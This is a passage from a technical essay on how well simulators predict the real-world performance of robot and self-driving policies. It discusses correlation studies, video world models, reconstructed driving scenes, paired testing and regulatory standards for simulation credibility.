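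One cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, and the policies had learned to use this as a shortcut. The real robot stopped on contact. Kadian and colleagues searched over settings for sliding and motor noise and chose the combination with the highest correlation, which was no sliding and no motor noise. This raised the correlation to 0.84.

Kadian and colleagues chose those settings using the same nine policies, so the correlation of 0.84 is probably higher than it would be on new policies. The choice of zero noise is also suspicious, since real motors are noisy, and they suggest that their noise model may not match the robot. Still, the change reduced the gap between simulated and real scores as well as improving the correlation. Their second score, which gives more credit for short paths, averaged 0.57 on the robot, compared with 0.67 in simulation with the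 competition settings and 0.52 with the tuned ones. For one policy, the tuned simulator's score was still 0.16 too low.

A later study, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), found an even larger effect. Simulated results correlated with real results at −0.48 on a standard benchmark and at 0.90 in simulations built to match the real experiments.

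For robot arms, Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that copy the look of two real laboratories. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, matched the colours of the objects and robot, and fitted the arm's control parameters to recorded motions. For six policies on one of the robots, the average correlation was 0.92 and the MMRV was 0.056. Averaging over many scenes with randomised appearance, as in domain randomisation, did worse, with a correlation of 0.78 and an MMRV of 0.143.

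The success rates were less accurate than the ranking. On drawer tasks, the best version of the simulator was wrong by 14 percentage points on average. Changing the objects' mass and friction altered success rates by up to 15%, but the ranking remained good. A simulator can therefore produce a good ranking even when its errors are large enough to make a transferred failure bound useless.

The correlation between simulated and real results may not hold for newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators on five more recent policies, using 1,115 real and 11,800 simulated runs across nine tasks. SIMPLER's average correlation was 0.40. REALM, a simulator with more realistic images and closely matched robot control, had the highest at 0.79.

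These correlations come from very few policies. The table's last column gives the 95% range for a single correlation of that size, assuming normally distributed success rates. Several of the values are averages over tasks or conditions, so the ranges are only approximate.

| Simulator and study | Policies | Correlation | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, competition settings (Kadian and colleagues) | 9 | 0.18 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
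| Habitat, tuned (Kadian and colleagues) | 9 | 0.84 | 0.41 to 0.97 |
| SIMPLER (Li and colleagues) | 6 | 0.92 | 0.45 to 0.99 |
| SIMPLER (*A Practical Recipe*) | 5 | 0.40 | −0.74 to 0.95 |
| REALM (*A Practical Recipe*) | 5 | 0.79 | −0.32 to 0.99 |

The real success rates are uncertain too. The 2026 study ran each policy five times on each of nine tasks under each type of disturbance, which gives 45 real runs per policy and disturbance type. If a policy succeeds half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is about 7 percentage points, so some of the rankings from real runs may be wrong.

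Fine-tuning the policies on a little data from REALM raised the correlation between its results and real-world results to 0.88. But a paired test must run the same policy in simulation and on the real robot, so this comparison doesn't qualify if the real robot still runs the original policy.

### Video models: good averages and uncertain single runs

Learned video simulators need no 3D models, and their reported correlations are often higher. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team tested one in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team fine-tuned the video model Veo to predict four camera views from a robot's planned movements. It then ran eight versions of one policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the video model and on a real two-armed robot. People watched each eight-second video and judged whether the task had succeeded.

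The model ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. *DreamTrue* found that other video models overestimate success. A simulator that underestimates success would be safe to rely on if it did so for every policy and scene, but an average over 80 combinations cannot show that. The team also saw objects appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

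They had more success using the model to look for dangerous behaviour. In one edited scene, the policy reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. A search like this needs no bound on the gap, because the real test confirms each failure. However, the search gives no evidence about failures that the video model cannot show.

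Some of the highest correlations come from an easier test, in which the simulator replays actions recorded on the robot. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies, each evaluated in the same 90 sessions. Its video model predicts what happened from the first image and the recorded actions. *OSCAR* (2026) uses the same kind of test for seven policies in 65 sessions. When a policy instead chooses its actions from predicted images, a small error in one image can change its next action. Replay avoids this problem, but it requires a real run first, so it cannot predict the failure rate of a policy that has never run on the robot.

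A paired correction needs simulated and real outcomes to agree on individual runs. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot policies, calls this outcome preservation, meaning that a generated run should succeed or fail as the real one would have. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) measures something similar, but its reference is a physics simulator rather than a real robot. An AI judge watched 256 generated clips and gave the right outcome for 64.5% with one video model and 66.4% with another. The same judge was right on 81.6% of the original videos, so part of the error came from the judge.

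If half of the runs succeeded and both kinds of mistake were equally common, an accuracy of 66.4% would correspond to a correlation of 0.33. Unlimited video simulation would then save at most 11% of the real tests, according to the control-variate formula.

Averages can hide errors for individual policies. Across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, *DreamTrue* has an overall bias of only 0.4 percentage points, but the typical error for a single combination is 7 points. Researchers who build these models nevertheless concentrate on ranking. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists the risk profile among the things an evaluator should preserve, but its central quantity is agreement on policy outcomes, and ranking correlation is a key measure. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that such agreement depends on which policies are tested.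 A simulator tuned on familiar policy versions may misrank a new policy that visits new states or exploits an error in the model.

### Reconstructed roads

Driving simulators increasingly rebuild recorded drives with neural networks, which can then render the scene from slightly different positions. NVIDIA's open-source AlpaSim does this in a closed loop, so the steering of the driving policy being tested changes the next image the policy receives. *Making Progress Measurable* (KE:SAI, 2026) describes a public competition, organised by KE:SAI, NVIDIA and the research group OpenDriveLab, that uses AlpaSim to score policies on thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries. The score penalises colliding, leaving the road and failing to make progress.

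The scenes are short. They last about 20 seconds on one track of the competition and 5.5 seconds on the other, according to *Argus* (2026), which tests a driving policy in AlpaSim. AlpaSim's images are faithful only near the original car's path, so the simulator keeps each drive within 4 m of that path on either side.

The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes where the original driver did not, the car behind will not react. The simulation can therefore produce a rear-end collision that a real driver would have avoided, and it cannot be used to measure how often real drivers fail to react in time. This matters because most of the serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed involved another vehicle hitting the Waymo from behind.

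The competition is not presented as a measure of real crash rates, and it is too small to be one, since even 9,000 scenes of 20 seconds add up to only 50 hours of driving. KE:SAI also has a research vehicle for real-world tests, which could supply paired runs.

As evidence of AlpaSim's realism, NVIDIA cites a reduction of up to 83% in the variance of real-world metrics. This figure matches Luo and colleagues' result for distance to the nearest vehicle. Their result still depended on real runs paired with simulated ones, and it concerned an average distance rather than a crash rate.

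*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaces AlpaSim's reconstructed images with a generative video model. Such a model can in principle produce views far from the recorded path, but no recorded images exist there to check them against. Checking the car's behaviour on a real road avoids this problem. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran the same driving software on a real vehicle, in an ordinary simulator and with reconstructed images. The reconstructed images gave trajectories closer to the real ones than the ordinary simulator did. There were only three runs of each kind, and three successes out of three show a success rate of at least 37% at 95% confidence.

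The self-driving truck company Waabi uses paired tests as its main measure of realism. It builds digital copies of real situations, runs the same software in each situation and its copy, and compares the truck's trajectories. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, told Tech Brew (2025) that matching trajectories across many situations would prove that simulation and reality do not differ. Waabi reports an average realism score of 99.7%.

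Conformance uses the same comparison, but transferring a bound requires a distance and the share of runs that stay within it. An average of 99.7% could mean that every run matches almost perfectly or, if the score averages over runs, that 997 runs in 1,000 match exactly and the other three, possibly the crashes, don't match at all. Urtasun's conclusion would also hold only for situations like the ones tested, and the number of pairs would limit how low a failure rate it could support.

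### What regulators ask for

*First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News, November 2026) described ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a new standard for judging driving simulators. It provides for qualifying how well the simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how engineers use it. The standard can support approval under UN Regulation No. 185, part of a newly adopted global framework that also includes Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Those rules require manufacturers to provide safety evidence from virtual, track and real-world tests combined, and to show that their test environments are credible and fit for purpose.

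Checks on development and use can catch mistakes that more sampling would not reveal. An auditor might find that engineers tuned the simulator on the same track runs they later used to validate it, or that they tested at speeds for which nobody had checked the tyre model. But neither check yields a δ or an ε. To transfer a bound, the performance assessment would have to establish how large the error is, in what share of runs, and with what confidence, for the particular driving system under approval. According to Highways News, Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to the standard, hopes it will be developed further to cover the latest simulation methods.

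The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, describes a credibility assessment in more detail. As adopted in 2022, it calls for manufacturers to compare simulated with real performance, trace uncertainty in the inputs and models through to the results, and add suitable safety margins. Each manufacturer sets the accuracy threshold through its own analysis, and the regulation fixes no common limit on the gap. For the vehicle's overall risk, it gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the worst-of-N formula, demonstrating that rate on the road alone would take 30 million hours without a death.

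Riedmaier and colleagues developed a way to calculate such a margin. They compare simulation with reality in a limited set of scenarios and fit a model of how the error varies with conditions such as speed. The model predicts the error, with an uncertainty interval, in scenarios that engineers have only simulated. The simulated result must still meet the legal limit after engineers add the predicted error.

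Suppose a simulated car stays 0.30 m from the lane marking in a bend at 100 km/h, and the rule requires at least 0.20 m. Suppose also that track tests showed the simulator overestimated this distance by 0.04 m at 60 km/h and 0.07 m at 80 km/h. Extrapolating linearly gives an error of 0.10 m at 100 km/h, which reduces the distance to exactly 0.20 m. The car passes by 0.10 m in the uncorrected simulation, but it fails after the correction if any allowance is made for uncertainty in the extrapolation.

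Unlike a correlation, the method accounts for the measured error in the safety decision. Its main weakness is extrapolating from tested to untested conditions. If the tyres begin to slide at 90 km/h, the real error at 100 km/h may be far above the line, and neither the simulator nor the track runs at lower speeds would show it.
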